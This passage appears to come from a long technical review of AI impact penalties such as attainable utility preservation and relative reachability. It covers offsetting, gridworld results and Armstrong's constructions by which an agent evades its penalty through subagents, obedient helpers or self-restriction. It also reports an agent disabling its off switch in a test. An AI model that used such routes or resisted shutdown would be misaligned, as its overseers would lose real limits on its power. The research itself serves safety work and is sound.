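AUP also penalises clearing the doorway, because it counts gains in attainable utility as well as losses. Each of the three moves raises the attainable utility of the doorway goal, from 97.03 to 98.01, then to 99 and then to 100. These gains add up to a deviation of 2.97, the same as for parking the cart. A robot that parks the cart and later clears it therefore has a total deviation of 5.94, against 2.97 for a robot that parks it and drives away. A version that counted only losses would not penalise clearing the doorway, but would still give the robot no reason to do it.

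Turner acknowledged this on AXRP when its host, Daniel Filan, raised the case of the front door that lets in the wind. Closing the door changes the agent's attainable utility again, which adds a second penalty. Turner said the agent is then "extra not going to do the right thing".

Inaction rollouts do look at the future, but the future they simulate is not the one the agent is planning. Krakovna and colleagues score a state by its *rollout value*:

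$$RV_x(s_t)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V_x\big(s^{(t)}_{t+k}\big)$$

Here x is a state to reach or a goal to pursue, and the brackets contain the state after the agent does nothing for k steps. In each term, the agent waits for k steps and then follows the best policy for x. The cart stays where it is while the robot waits, so rollouts don't change the penalty for moving it.

### Sushi, Vase and Box

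Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines and measures on three gridworlds. Their agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate value estimate for every action in every state. It trained for 9,000 episodes with a gradually falling share of random moves, then for 1,000 with none. For each combination, they tried eight values of the penalty weight β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a performance score hidden from the agent. The results are averages over 20 runs, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. Because each combination is reported at its best β, a reported failure means that none of the eight values worked.

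On the Sushi board, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the customer's dish off the conveyor belt. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8, meaning it mostly left the dish alone. Adding relative reachability or attainable utility with the starting-state baseline lowered the score to 0. The penalty treats a change that the agent did not cause as the agent's own, so the agent stops it. Researchers call this *interference*.

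Leike and colleagues built Box, a box-pushing board. The shortest path jams the box into a corner, and a slightly longer one pushes it to the right, where it can still be moved. Agents with the unreachability penalty scored 0 with every baseline. The agent can push the box back from the right, but the agent then ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state after either path. The penalty is therefore at its maximum of 1 on both paths, and the agent takes the shorter one.

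This fault is *magnitude insensitivity*. Once an agent has done one irreversible thing, unreachability gives it no reason to avoid the next, which Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, calls a "what the hell effect". Relative reachability corrects this by counting states. A room with ten vases, each whole or broken, has 1,024 possible states if we ignore everything else in it. Breaking one vase puts half of them permanently out of reach, so the penalty with γ_r = 1 is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75 and a third to 0.875, whereas unreachability is 1 from the first vase on. The increases shrink to about 0.001 by the tenth vase, but the agent always has some reason to spare the next one.

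The danger in Vase is offsetting. The agent earns 50 for lifting the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. With no penalty, it scored 0.98.

The table lists the boards that each combination failed. Measures marked "losses only" ignore gains, and those marked "all changes" count them. Krakovna and colleagues left out undiscounted attainable utility because it did not converge.

| Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
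|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Box | Vase, Box | Box |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Box | Box | Box |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Sushi | Vase | none |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Sushi | none | none |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all changes | Sushi | Vase | none |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | Sushi | Vase, in some runs | none |
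| Attainable utility, discounted, all changes | Sushi | Vase | none |

The robot would leave the cart in the doorway under every combination of measure and baseline that passed all three boards. Undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline gives no penalty for leaving it there. The combinations with the stepwise baseline either do the same or penalize the robot when it parks the cart but give it no reason to come back. The robot would have a reason to return for the cart only under a discounted measure with the starting-state or inaction baseline, and all of those combinations failed at least one board.

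None of the boards tests for this kind of failure, since even on Box an agent that leaves the box out of place can get full marks.

### Why a reason to undo is also a reason to offset

The same calculation that would send the robot back to the doorway also leads an agent to break the vase it has rescued. Suppose that, under the inaction baseline, the agent would need five steps to put the vase back and let the belt break it. Discounted unreachability is then 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.05, and the agent incurs this penalty at every step until the episode ends or the vase is broken. Since it has already collected its reward of 50, it puts the vase back to end the penalty.

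In both cases, a small penalty recurs until the world matches the baseline again. People want the doorway cleared and the vase left alone, but the formula doesn't represent these preferences. Any penalty that rewards an agent for actually reversing its effects will also reward it for reversing the effects the task was meant to produce, unless something else distinguishes them from side effects. On AXRP, Filan gave the extreme example of an agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

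Undiscounted unreachability avoids offsetting in Vase because it ignores changes the agent could undo. After rescuing the vase, the agent could still put it back on the belt and let it break, so the broken-vase state stays fully reachable and there is no penalty to avoid by offsetting. The outcome is good because the agent never does this. In the doorway case, the penalty also doesn't depend on whether the agent will actually undo the change, so the agent leaves the cart where it is.

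Undiscounted relative reachability fails Vase again if it counts gains as well as losses, because rescuing the vase makes some states reachable that can never be reached from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a penalty meant to cover reversible changes has to use the stepwise baseline, but then the agent has no reason to undo anything.

Krakovna and co-workers suggested a solution in 2020. The designer keeps the inaction baseline, which allows every kind of offsetting, and rewards the agent in every state where the task remains done. An agent rewarded for each step that a vase is intact would lose reward by breaking it. This would work well for the cart, since the robot would still be penalized for the blocked doorway and the delivery reward would not depend on keeping it blocked.

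Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, states in which the task is done can have bad side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept them. Second, many tasks have no clear finished state and give reward gradually. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is done has a new reason to avoid being shut down. They call offsetting "still an unsolved problem".

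Filan suggested two other ideas to Turner. The first was to distinguish the agents in an environment from the rest of it, so that an AI system would offset the effects of the wind but not those of a person's choices. The second was to distinguish what the system did as a means from what it did as an end, so that it would close the door it opened on the way to the shop but leave cancer cured. The second idea gives the right answer for the cart, because the robot parked it only to shorten its route. Turner thought both ideas might work in practice, but expected them to get messy and leave edge cases that could be exploited. Someone would also have to decide which effects were means. If the robot decides, it could class the parked cart as part of the job and save three moves.

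### The experiments on attainable utility

*Conservative Agency* tested AUP on five small boards, one of them built around an off switch. On the other four, the agent could jam a crate into a corner, bump into a pacing person, rescue a vase then put it back on a belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone. Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary goals that each gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The main agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the board.

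With the stepwise baseline, AUP produced the best outcome on all four. A learner with no penalty jammed the crate and bumped into the person. AUP with the starting-state baseline blocked the pallet. Discounted relative reachability and AUP with the inaction baseline both put the vase back. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to do just as well if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains, so the comparison is better evidence about baselines than about the choice between states and goals.

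On the crate board, AUP kept the crate out of the corner with only five random auxiliary goals, even though nobody had told the agent anything about crates. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and no auxiliary goal could earn anything afterward. The penalty for finishing was therefore λ, and the net reward was 1 − λ.

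In 2019, Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley released a harder benchmark based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells. *SafeLife 1.0* concluded that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

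Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli did so the following year. Their boards had billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds. The boards contained fragile patterns of green cells that did not affect the task reward. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells at the end of an episode differed from how they would have been without the agent. Random reward functions would have been too hard to learn at this size, so the researchers trained a small neural network to compress each view of the board into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward.

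The comparison is with an agent that used the same learning algorithm and had no penalty.

| Task | Side effects with AUP, relative to no penalty | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, static board | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells, static board | about 75% | about the same |
| Build grey cells, static board with more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build grey cells, board with random new cells | 39% | 11% higher |

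These were strong results for a method that had no information about green cells, but they varied a good deal with the boards the generator produced. In a later set of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half the side effects in place. The researchers tested the agents on the same boards they had trained on. A heavier penalty eventually stopped the agent from moving at all.

The study also tested a simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. Agents given this penalty protected green cells better than AUP agents on two of the static boards, but they earned less reward, and on the board with random new cells they usually earned none. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to reversibility. They write that an agent might move crates around "and then put them back later", which AUP would penalise only slightly but the simpler penalty discouraged.

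AUP's penalty for moving the crates would have been just as small if the agent had never put them back. The simpler penalty has its faults, but it keeps penalizing the agent for a displaced crate until the crate is back in place. The side-effect score counts only green cells, so the experiment can't show what the agents did with the crates.

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) continued the study of side effects in SafeLife, on the grounds that earlier methods had mostly stayed within simple gridworlds. Turner included both AUP studies in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the AUP penalty for AI agents. It replaces the attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers and adjusts the penalty's weight during use to hold the rate of bad outcomes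 to a chosen target.

### Power instead of reversibility

The thesis title reflects what Turner came to see as the purpose of AUP. He replied to Armstrong's bucket of water example that AUP hardly concerns literal reversibility. On AXRP he distinguished a modest use of impact penalties, keeping a robot from breaking things, from an ambitious one, keeping a very capable system from taking control away from people. In the ambitious case, he said, the greatest loss would come from the system seeking power, and broken vases would matter much less. By that standard the parked cart is hardly a failure, since it doesn't make the robot any harder to correct.

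*Conservative Agency* describes reward design as a repeated game in which the designers write a reward function, watch what the agent does, correct the function, and let the agent continue. After the correction, the agent actually pursues the new goal as well as it can, so the designers get its attainable utility for that goal. This is why a maximum over policies could seem the right thing to measure.

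In the hospital, staff would complain about the doorway, the designers would add clear doorways to the reward, and the robot would clear this one in three moves. If the complaint and the new reward came immediately, the loss would be 2.97, the same as the penalty. If they took 100 steps, the loss would be about 64, even with the robot still next to the cart. If nobody ever noticed the problem, the loss would be 100.

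Filan asked why the penalty measures the robot's ability to achieve goals when the harm is that people lose their own ability to do so. Turner answered that this is largely for convenience, since designers know which actions a robot can take but find it hard to list what a person can do. Measuring the robot's ability instead works as long as people can correct the robot and it can still do the right thing afterwards. Turner agreed that using AUP is "implicitly kind of predicated on some kind of corrigibility", meaning that the robot accepts correction.

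By 2021 Turner had become less hopeful about the ambitious use. He expected competing firms to allow their systems more and more impact, and pointed out that a penalty doesn't address *inner alignment*, the problem of getting training to produce an agent that pursues the goal its designers specified. He still saw some chance of finding a measure that would penalise an agent for greatly increasing its ability to pursue its main goal, but doubted there was a clean way to do so.

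Changes that can be undone still get a smaller penalty when the penalty targets power, because the limit that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli proved applies to power as well. Suppose a robot can take a hospital's master key from its hook in three moves and put it back in three. With γ = 0.99, taking the key changes the robot's attainable utility for any goal by at most 2.97, because without the key, the robot could still get it three moves later. But the nurses can't open the locked rooms for as long as the robot keeps the key.

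## How an agent can lower its penalty by restricting itself

The robot with the master key could avoid even that small penalty by keeping the key in a compartment that always takes three moves to open. For any goal that needs the key, the robot would then be about as far from success as when the key hung on its hook. Its attainable utility would be roughly unchanged, so the penalty would fall to about zero, even though the nurses still couldn't get into the locked rooms.

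Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) generalizes this trick. The main impact penalties depend on what an agent could do in the future, so an agent can evade them by restricting what it can do. The clearest way to do this is to use a *subagent*, a second system that the agent builds or programs to act in its place. Armstrong's examples are arguments about an ideal planner on a small board, not experiments.

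### Two buttons and some spare parts

A robot on a gridworld can move one square at a time, do nothing, speak, or handle objects in the eight squares around it. Three loose pieces lie to its west, and it can assemble them into a second robot with the same abilities. Its task is to get a blue button in the east pressed. The first time any robot steps on the button, the reward is 1 multiplied by the discount factor γ for every turn taken. A door just west of the button lets robots through but not back.

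The penalty uses a single auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. The red button stands for some power the designers don't want the robot to gain. The robot starts eight moves away from it, so its attainable utility for this goal is

$$V(s_0)=\gamma^{8}$$

or about 0.92 with γ = 0.99. One move from the button it would be 0.99. The robot maximises its task reward minus ωD, where D measures how far V has moved from its baseline value and ω is the penalty's weight.

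### Building a subagent under the stepwise baseline

With the stepwise inaction baseline, an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty, because the current state and the baseline state are then the same. If the agent builds a subagent and then stands still, it can be penalized only for the construction, whatever the subagent does afterward.

The robot assembles the second machine without its legs, writes its program, and attaches the legs last. The program makes the machine do nothing for two turns and then follow any policy the robot likes. At every stage, the robot's fastest way of getting the red button pressed is still to walk there itself, which takes as long as before. Its attainable utility hasn't changed, so it incurs no penalty, even though the second machine will be completely unconstrained two turns later.

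In an earlier post, Armstrong gave a more abstract version that makes the role of reversal clear. He assumed the agent can build the subagent in one action and the subagent can see which policy its builder is following. The subagent is programmed to take itself apart on its first turn if the builder has started to pursue the auxiliary goal, and otherwise to work on the task.

AUP scores an action by supposing that the agent then pursues the auxiliary goal as well as it can. Under that supposition, the subagent dismantles itself and everything is as it was, so

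$$Q_R(s,\text{build})=Q_R(s,\varnothing)$$

and the penalty for building is zero. The dismantling is an undo that happens only if the builder starts pursuing a goal that it will never pursue.

A commenter objected that this was circular, because the subagent's behaviour depends on which action is best for the auxiliary goal, which in turn depends on how the subagent will behave. Armstrong answered that the builder wrote the program and so knows how the subagent will respond. The subagent doesn't need to understand anything, since a machine wired to get out of the way whenever its builder starts moving would be enough.

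Inaction rollouts, which simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing, are a better defence. The builder does nothing after finishing the subagent, so the simulated and real futures are the same, and the subagent can't behave well in one and badly in the other. If the rollouts assumed another fixed policy, the subagent could behave well while its builder followed that policy and act without restriction otherwise. Armstrong concludes that inaction rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into a full inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the subagent.

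Commenters on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (Armstrong, 2020) dispute how serious the problem is when rollouts are used. One saw no point in studying the stepwise baseline without rollouts, since it then misses every delayed effect, with or without subagents. With rollouts, the designer could choose auxiliary goals that any subagent would inevitably affect, such as a reward for reaching any state except the one before the subagent was created.

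Armstrong replied in the comments that this would require a general way to identify subagents, a problem he feels is unsolvable. The commenter pointed out that a designer would only have to identify the starting state. That seems right, but a reward for being anywhere except the starting state would be triggered by a moved cup as easily as by a new robot, so it gives no special protection against subagents.

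Armstrong's other reply, which is harder to answer, is that a subagent only needs to incur a lower penalty than any other useful course of action, not avoid the penalty entirely. Designers want the agent to do something, so they will set the penalty's weight low enough to allow some impact. An intelligent subagent can also adjust the auxiliary values much more finely than ordinary actions can. The commenter agreed that switching to an inaction baseline could benefit the agent. Rollouts can penalise a driver for every turn of the wheel on a winding road, because doing nothing would mean a crash. The inaction baseline avoids this problem.

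### Walking past the red button

With the full inaction baseline, the comparison is always with a robot that never moved, so the baseline value stays at γ⁸. Armstrong takes increases in attainable utility first:

$$D(s_t)=\max\left(0,\;V(s_t)-\gamma^{8}\right)$$

The robot now incurs a penalty whenever it is fewer than eight moves from the red button. The short corridor to the blue button passes through that zone. If ω is large, the robot takes a winding corridor of 28 moves instead, for a reward of γ²⁸, or about 0.75. A subagent could take the short corridor in nine moves, for a reward of about 0.91 before counting the time needed to build the subagent. Building it is worthwhile if construction takes fewer than 19 turns and incurs no penalty.

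The subagent passes directly above the red button and could press it in one move. This does not raise the penalty, because V measures how soon the *builder* could get the button pressed. The builder is still eight moves away, and the subagent doesn't take orders. If the subagent obeyed a shout of "go south!", the builder could get the button pressed in one turn, and V would rise to 0.99. The builder keeps its penalty at zero by giving up control over the subagent.

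An obvious response is to measure what the agent and its subagent could do together. That requires a way to recognise a subagent, and Armstrong doubts that such a way exists. If the robot rolls a boulder down the corridor, the boulder can't turn south because of its momentum, just as the subagent can't because of its programming. He asks what the difference is, given that the laws of physics fix both paths.

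Under this baseline, the subagent's one restriction is that it must not press the red button. If the only way to the blue button leads over the red one, a subagent that takes it will press the red button, and the builder could then achieve the auxiliary goal by waiting. V rises towards 1 as the subagent approaches, and the builder incurs a penalty at each step. The subagent's rule is still weaker than the builder's, which is to avoid even being able to press the red button. Armstrong compares this weaker rule to "twenty billion questions", his older proposal to penalise changes in the expected values of a huge list of variables, regardless of what the agent could have done to them.

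In one variation, Armstrong changes the auxiliary goal so that it gives a reward only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. A subagent can now walk onto the red button, stay one extra turn to cancel the effect, and walk on to the blue button without its builder incurring a penalty. The builder can't do the same, because its penalty is calculated as if it would follow the best policy for the auxiliary goal, which would never take the extra turn. The maximum over policies can therefore leave out an undo that the agent is certain to perform, even though it can include one that the agent will never perform.

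Sometimes a subagent is the only way to avoid the penalty altogether. If Armstrong removes the one-way door, a robot approaching the blue button by the long corridor comes within seven, six, five and then four moves of the red one. The total penalty is

$$\omega\sum_{j=4}^{7}\left(\gamma^{j}-\gamma^{8}\right)$$

or about 0.09ω with γ = 0.99. A robot that stays at its starting point and sends a subagent incurs nothing.

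### Orders the agent will never give

AUP also penalises losses of attainable utility, and building an independent subagent doesn't help the robot avoid this penalty. Armstrong changes the example by putting the red button 15 moves from the robot's starting point, which makes V about 0.86, and removing the subagent's legs. The robot must now give up its own legs to make the subagent mobile. Without legs, the robot can no longer get the red button pressed, so V falls to zero and the penalty rises by 0.86. The subagent could try to make up for this by hurrying to press the red button itself, but the button works only once, so V would be zero from then on.

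An *obedient* subagent avoids the loss. The immobile builder could order the subagent onto the red button at any time, which keeps V high. The builder then orders it past the red button to the blue one. In Armstrong's analysis, it doesn't matter that the subagent will never step on the red button, as long as the builder could in theory order it to.

The full AUP penalty counts changes in both directions, so the builder must keep V exactly at its baseline. Armstrong returns to a baseline of eight moves and again gives the subagent the only pair of legs. The subagent must stay within eight squares of the red button and be ready to reach it on command in exactly eight turns. V is then γ⁸ at every step. He compares this to carrying little cash but having a bank card. If a person is penalized for changes in how much cash they could have, the card preserves that ability, so they can spend freely.

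An *Appendix* to the series applies the idea to an agent that becomes very powerful. On this board, stepping on any of several glowing squares lets a robot teleport from then on. Robots can reach the red button only by teleporting, so the auxiliary goal measures how close the robot is to gaining that ability. The penalised robot zigzags down a corridor to keep a constant distance from the glowing squares, but its subagent walks onto one of them. The subagent can also promise to teleport to the red button two turns after its builder asks, and then dismantle the builder until it can do little but ask. The builder never asks, but the penalty stays low because it could.

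A promise of this kind would also lower the penalty for the parked cart. Discounted unreachability was 0.41 when the robot was fifty moves away from the position where it could clear the doorway in three. Suppose the robot leaves a helper beside the cart that will clear the doorway when told to. Giving the order takes one turn and clearing the doorway takes three, so unreachability is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 0.04, as long as the robot stays within earshot. The measured loss is then about a tenth of what it was, but the cart stays in the doorway because the robot has no reason to give the order.

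Armstrong imagines an extreme case of this, in which the original agent is shut inside a larger machine and never speaks. The outer machine is committed to obeying it in certain circumstances that will never arise, and has a weaker penalty of its own. In effect, the outer machine is the original agent with fewer restrictions.

An agent can lower its penalty without a second machine. In the first gridworld, a robot that could stop itself from turning while it walks could not turn towards the red button. It could then take the short corridor itself, and V would never rise.

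### Why AUP suffers more than relative reachability

Armstrong also explains in general terms why gains and losses behave so differently. For a given auxiliary goal, let P_A be the most that the agent could achieve, given how it has programmed the subagent. Let P_{A,SA} be the most that the two could achieve if both were free to pursue the goal. Freeing the subagent can only help, so

$$P_{A,SA}\ \ge\ P_A$$

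A penalty on losses falls as ability rises, so the pair would never deserve a larger penalty than the agent receives, and limiting the agent's penalty also limits the pair's. A penalty on gains rises with ability, so the pair would deserve a penalty at least as large as the agent's. The pair may be far more capable than the agent alone, and the agent's penalty doesn't limit the difference. It limits only what the pair actually achieves for the auxiliary goal, since that can't exceed P_A.

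These are his results for three measures, with the stepwise baseline taken without rollouts:

| Measure | Does a subagent neutralise the penalty? Stepwise baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | No |
| AUP | Yes | Mostly |

Under the inaction baseline, then, subagents let an agent become stronger than the penalty allows but not weaker. Armstrong notes that the opposite would have been better for limiting impact. He thinks the result undermines the spirit of AUP much more than that of relative reachability, because AUP was meant to limit an agent's power, whereas relative reachability was meant to keep many states reachable. The difference comes from whether the penalty counts gains or losses, not from whether it uses goals or states. A version of AUP that counted only losses would withstand subagents as well as relative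 reachability does, but it wouldn't limit power.

The only part of relative reachability that remains is the requirement that the agent stay able to return to earlier states, perhaps through an obedient helper that it never uses.

It is uncertain how far the argument extends beyond small boards. One objection, from a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, is that a powerful subagent might not be as free as Armstrong supposed, since it would have to keep balancing out changes in its builder's attainable utility. Armstrong replied that this constraint is mild. The subagent has the same goal as its builder, but the penalty refers only to the builder, so the subagent can control the penalty by helping or weakening the builder as needed. He concedes that the constraints multiply when there are many auxiliary goals. He also thinks his argument is most open to criticism at the construction stage,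 because the agent has to assemble the subagent step by step without triggering the penalty. He argues that since a human has already found several ways to do this, a much more capable agent would find more.

### Blocking moves the agent would never make

In July 2020, Armstrong followed his work on subagents with *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (Armstrong, 2020), which examines the incentive behind them. He calls an agent *time-inconsistent* if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. He expects a well-designed agent not to want this, apart from special cases in game theory and anthropics, because another party could exploit the wish to take reward from the agent and give nothing in return.

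In his example, the auxiliary goal gives a reward of p for the first visit to a red button, and the task gives a reward of r for the first visit to a blue one. The robot starts seven moves from the red button. A short route to the blue button takes eight moves and passes within three moves of the red one. A long route takes 46 moves and goes as far as 30 moves away from it. AUP with the stepwise baseline penalises every approach and every retreat, so the totals are

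$$\text{short: } r\gamma^{8}-2p\left(\gamma^{3}-\gamma^{7}\right)$$

$$\text{long: } r\gamma^{46}-2p\left(\gamma^{7}-\gamma^{30}\right)$$

Now suppose that the robot can block itself, at no cost, from moving south for the next n turns, with n above 30. The red button is to the south, so the quickest way to reach it is now to wait above it until the block ends and then take three steps. The robot incurs one penalty when it sets the block. It can then walk the short route without any more, because its distance from the red button no longer affects how soon it could press it:

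$$\text{block, then short: } r\gamma^{8}-p\left(\gamma^{7}-\gamma^{n+3}\right)$$

With r = 2, p = 1, γ = 0.9 and n = 31, the three plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Task reward | Total penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Long route | 0.02 | 0.87 | −0.86 |
| Block south, then short route | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Armstrong states that blocking beats both routes, but this depends on the discount factor and the length of the block. With γ = 0.99 and the same 31-turn block, the penalty would be about 0.22 for blocking and 0.08 for the short route, so the robot would not restrict its options. A shorter block would have a smaller penalty.

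The robot gets no reward for pressing the red button and would never go south, so the block rules out only moves it would never have made. Ruling them out still lowers the penalty, because the penalty depends on the best policy for pressing the red button, and that policy would use those moves. People usually restrict themselves for a different reason, to resist temptation, as when someone gives a friend their car keys before drinking.

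*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Armstrong, 2020) asks whether the fault lies in this maximum over policies or in a baseline that changes every turn. Armstrong writes the penalty as a function

$$f(\mu,\mathcal A,s_t,s'_t)$$

where μ is the environment, 𝒜 is the set of actions available to the agent, and the states are the present one and its baseline. Suppose the penalty doesn't depend on 𝒜. With the starting-state or inaction baseline, nothing the agent does affects s′, so the penalty is an ordinary reward for being in certain states. With the stepwise baseline, it depends on the present state and the one before, which is also a common kind of reward. An agent with an ordinary reward gains nothing by shrinking its own set of choices. The baseline is therefore not to blame. The incentive appears because the penalty depends on 𝒜, through the search for the best policy.

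Armstrong qualifies this result. Removing "south" from the robot's actions can also be described as entering a new state of the world in which moving south has the same effect as doing nothing. Under this description, the set of actions is fixed and the robot is formally time-consistent. But it still has an incentive to enter that state, so it behaves as before.

A commenter questioned whether the example was fair, arguing that if an agent can break its own legs, the model of the environment should include that among its actions. Leaving it out is an error separate from any fault in the reward. The *Alignment Newsletter* made a similar point but drew a different lesson. If the designer includes the restriction in the environment, the penalty becomes a reward that depends on whether the agent has restricted itself, which nobody wanted. Even with the model corrected, the robot still has a reason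 to break its legs.

The commenter's more important objection is that whether self-restriction lowers the penalty depends on who computes it. An outside evaluator could calculate what the agent could do as if it had never restricted itself, and the restriction would then gain it nothing. If the evaluator took the agent's restrictions into account, the agent could manipulate it by announcing that it will always follow the policy with the smallest penalty. An evaluator that believed this would leave every other action out of the calculation.

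An outside evaluator would stop a robot from lowering its penalty with a promise alone, but it couldn't safely ignore every restriction. If the hospital robot threw away its tow hitch, it could no longer clear the doorway, but an evaluator that overlooked this would still treat the cart as three moves from being cleared. The evaluator would have to distinguish promises from physical facts, and Armstrong's boulder shows why that is difficult when the promise is part of a machine's programming.

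It can be good for an agent to restrict itself. Another commenter noted that an agent might accept a specialised increase in its abilities instead of a general one, which is what designers would want.

### Using the agent's own goal as the auxiliary goal

Turner proposed a fix three days after Armstrong published his illustrated account. He began with an example of the same loophole, in which the auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, as a stand-in for power. The agent could build a device that monitors its behaviour and, whenever it starts to pursue survival, holds its chance of survival at the old level. It could then gain any amount of power without raising the penalty.

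Turner proposed replacing the separate auxiliary goal with the agent's own task reward, R. Agents usually gain power to achieve their own goals better, so he proposed penalising that improvement directly. A subagent that limited the agent's ability to achieve R would then work against the agent's own goal, so he asked why the agent would build one.

A short inequality supports this. The agent actually maximises R_AUP, which is R minus a penalty, and subtracting a penalty can't increase the total. In every state, therefore,

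$$V_R(s)\ \ge\ V_{R_{\text{AUP}}}(s)$$

If the agent can't become much better at achieving R, it can't become much better at achieving R_AUP than that ceiling allows.

Turner then made three more changes. He left the immediate reward out of the comparison, so that the agent isn't penalised for simply doing its task. He divided by the amount the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step, because a very capable agent's gains may be small in absolute terms and still matter. And he penalised only increases, since a cautious plan often leaves the agent less able to achieve its goal. Let W(a) be the attainable utility for R that the agent can expect to have one step after taking action a in state s. The resulting penalty is

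$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(W(a)-W(\varnothing),\,0\big)}{V_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

If doing nothing is already the best action, the denominator is zero, and the agent does nothing.

He tested the formula on the small board with an off switch. With the original AUP penalty, a learning agent disabled the switch and finished the level whenever λ was 1 or less. The revised penalty was an improvement on this one board, where the agent resisted shutdown only when λ was 0.125 or less and incurred no penalty for finishing the level.

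Victoria Krakovna thought the revision gave up too much, writing that the revised version "cannot avoid side effects even in principle". An impact penalty is needed only because an agent's reward doesn't cover everything people care about. Random auxiliary goals might cover some of what the reward omits, but the agent's own goal can't. The parked cart supports her objection. None of the hospital robot's tasks uses that doorway, so parking the cart there helps the robot with its own job only by shortening its route. Jamming the cart there permanently would affect the penalty no more than leaving it where three moves could clear it.

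Krakovna also described an AI system whose task is to design new viruses in a laboratory. The revised penalty would apply when the system read biology textbooks, because reading would make it better at its task. It would not apply if the system accidentally let a virus escape and caused a pandemic, unless the pandemic helped it design more viruses.

Turner agreed that the revised formula would do badly at preventing ordinary side effects. He had designed it for the ambitious use of AUP, against superintelligent systems that seek power. He thought such a system might avoid breaking vases anyway, as long as people had power over it. Krakovna wasn't convinced that power-seeking would be the main route to disaster. She argued that the world is fragile enough for a system to cause a catastrophe without first taking control.

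Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether the aim made sense, because he didn't know what it would mean to optimise for something without becoming more able to optimise for it. Turner gave the example of a factory manager who must make many paperclips this month but will be fired for increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, buy better steel or make the staff work longer hours. Turner called these good questions. He later granted that Shah and others had given good arguments against his preliminary equations, but still felt that a better version of the idea might exist.

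### A subagent that starts one turn late

The revised formula also left a loophole. Turner published it himself, crediting Armstrong and a commenter named Ofer, who had noticed it first. The loophole relies on the one comparison the revision hadn't changed, between acting and doing nothing for a single step.

Suppose the agent needs ten turns to build a powerful subagent that will maximise R, and that this is close to the best plan for R. The agent programs the subagent in advance to hold the agent back for one turn before starting work if it is ready on turn 10, but to start at once if it is ready on turn 11.

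At each stage of construction, the penalty compares continuing to build with pausing for one turn. If the builder continues, the subagent is ready on time and then wastes a turn. If the builder pauses, the subagent is ready a turn late and wastes none. The expected value of R is the same in both cases, so building doesn't increase it and incurs no penalty. Once the subagent is running, the builder does nothing more, and the penalty stays at zero.

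In the original gridworld, the subagent waited two turns so that its builder's ability to reach the red button wouldn't change. Here the delay keeps the builder's ability to achieve its own goal the same whether it builds or pauses. In both cases, the agent restricts what would happen on a branch used in the formula, then continues with its preferred plan.

Armstrong told Turner that the underlying problem was an agent's ability to add arbitrary restrictions to its own future actions, and that subagents were just a clear illustration of it. Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive. He was optimistic at the time, writing that people had announced many fatal problems with AUP before and that most had turned out to be solvable design problems. In a footnote, he acknowledged that this one had survived all his other improvements, which was some evidence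 that it was harder.

Turner later added a warning to his proposal that applies to the whole exchange. The proposal assumes that a reward function specifies a goal the agent then pursues, which he now calls a misconception. He now thinks a reward signal is often more like a setting for how strongly each training example changes the system. A trained system may therefore never compute its penalty or look for ways around it, and it would build subagents only if training had happened to reinforce that kind of behaviour. Armstrong's constructions apply most directly to a system that explicitly plans to maximise a reward that includes the penalty, as the main agent in *Conservative Agency* did.

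## Option value when the option will not be used

Designers of impact penalties can reasonably treat a change as milder when someone could undo it. Economists have argued since the 1970s that keeping a choice open has value before anyone knows whether the choice will matter. On this view, a robot that parks a cart in a doorway does less damage than one that welds the door shut, even if nobody has moved the cart yet. How much less depends on whether the people or machines that could move the cart will do so.

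### Quasi-option value

The OECD describes *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974 for decisions about developing natural areas, and Claude Henry published a related analysis the same year. Fisher and Michael Hanemann set out quasi-option value in a two-period model in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), and Hanemann later examined the concept in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989).

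Suppose a council can drain a wetland now or in ten years, and nobody can restore it afterwards. Draining it now brings a certain gain of 1 over the first ten years. After that, a drained wetland will be worth either 6 or −4, with equal probability, and by then the council will know which. Leaving the wetland alone is worth 0. The council has three plans to compare:

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
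| Drain now | 1 + 3 − 2 = 2 |
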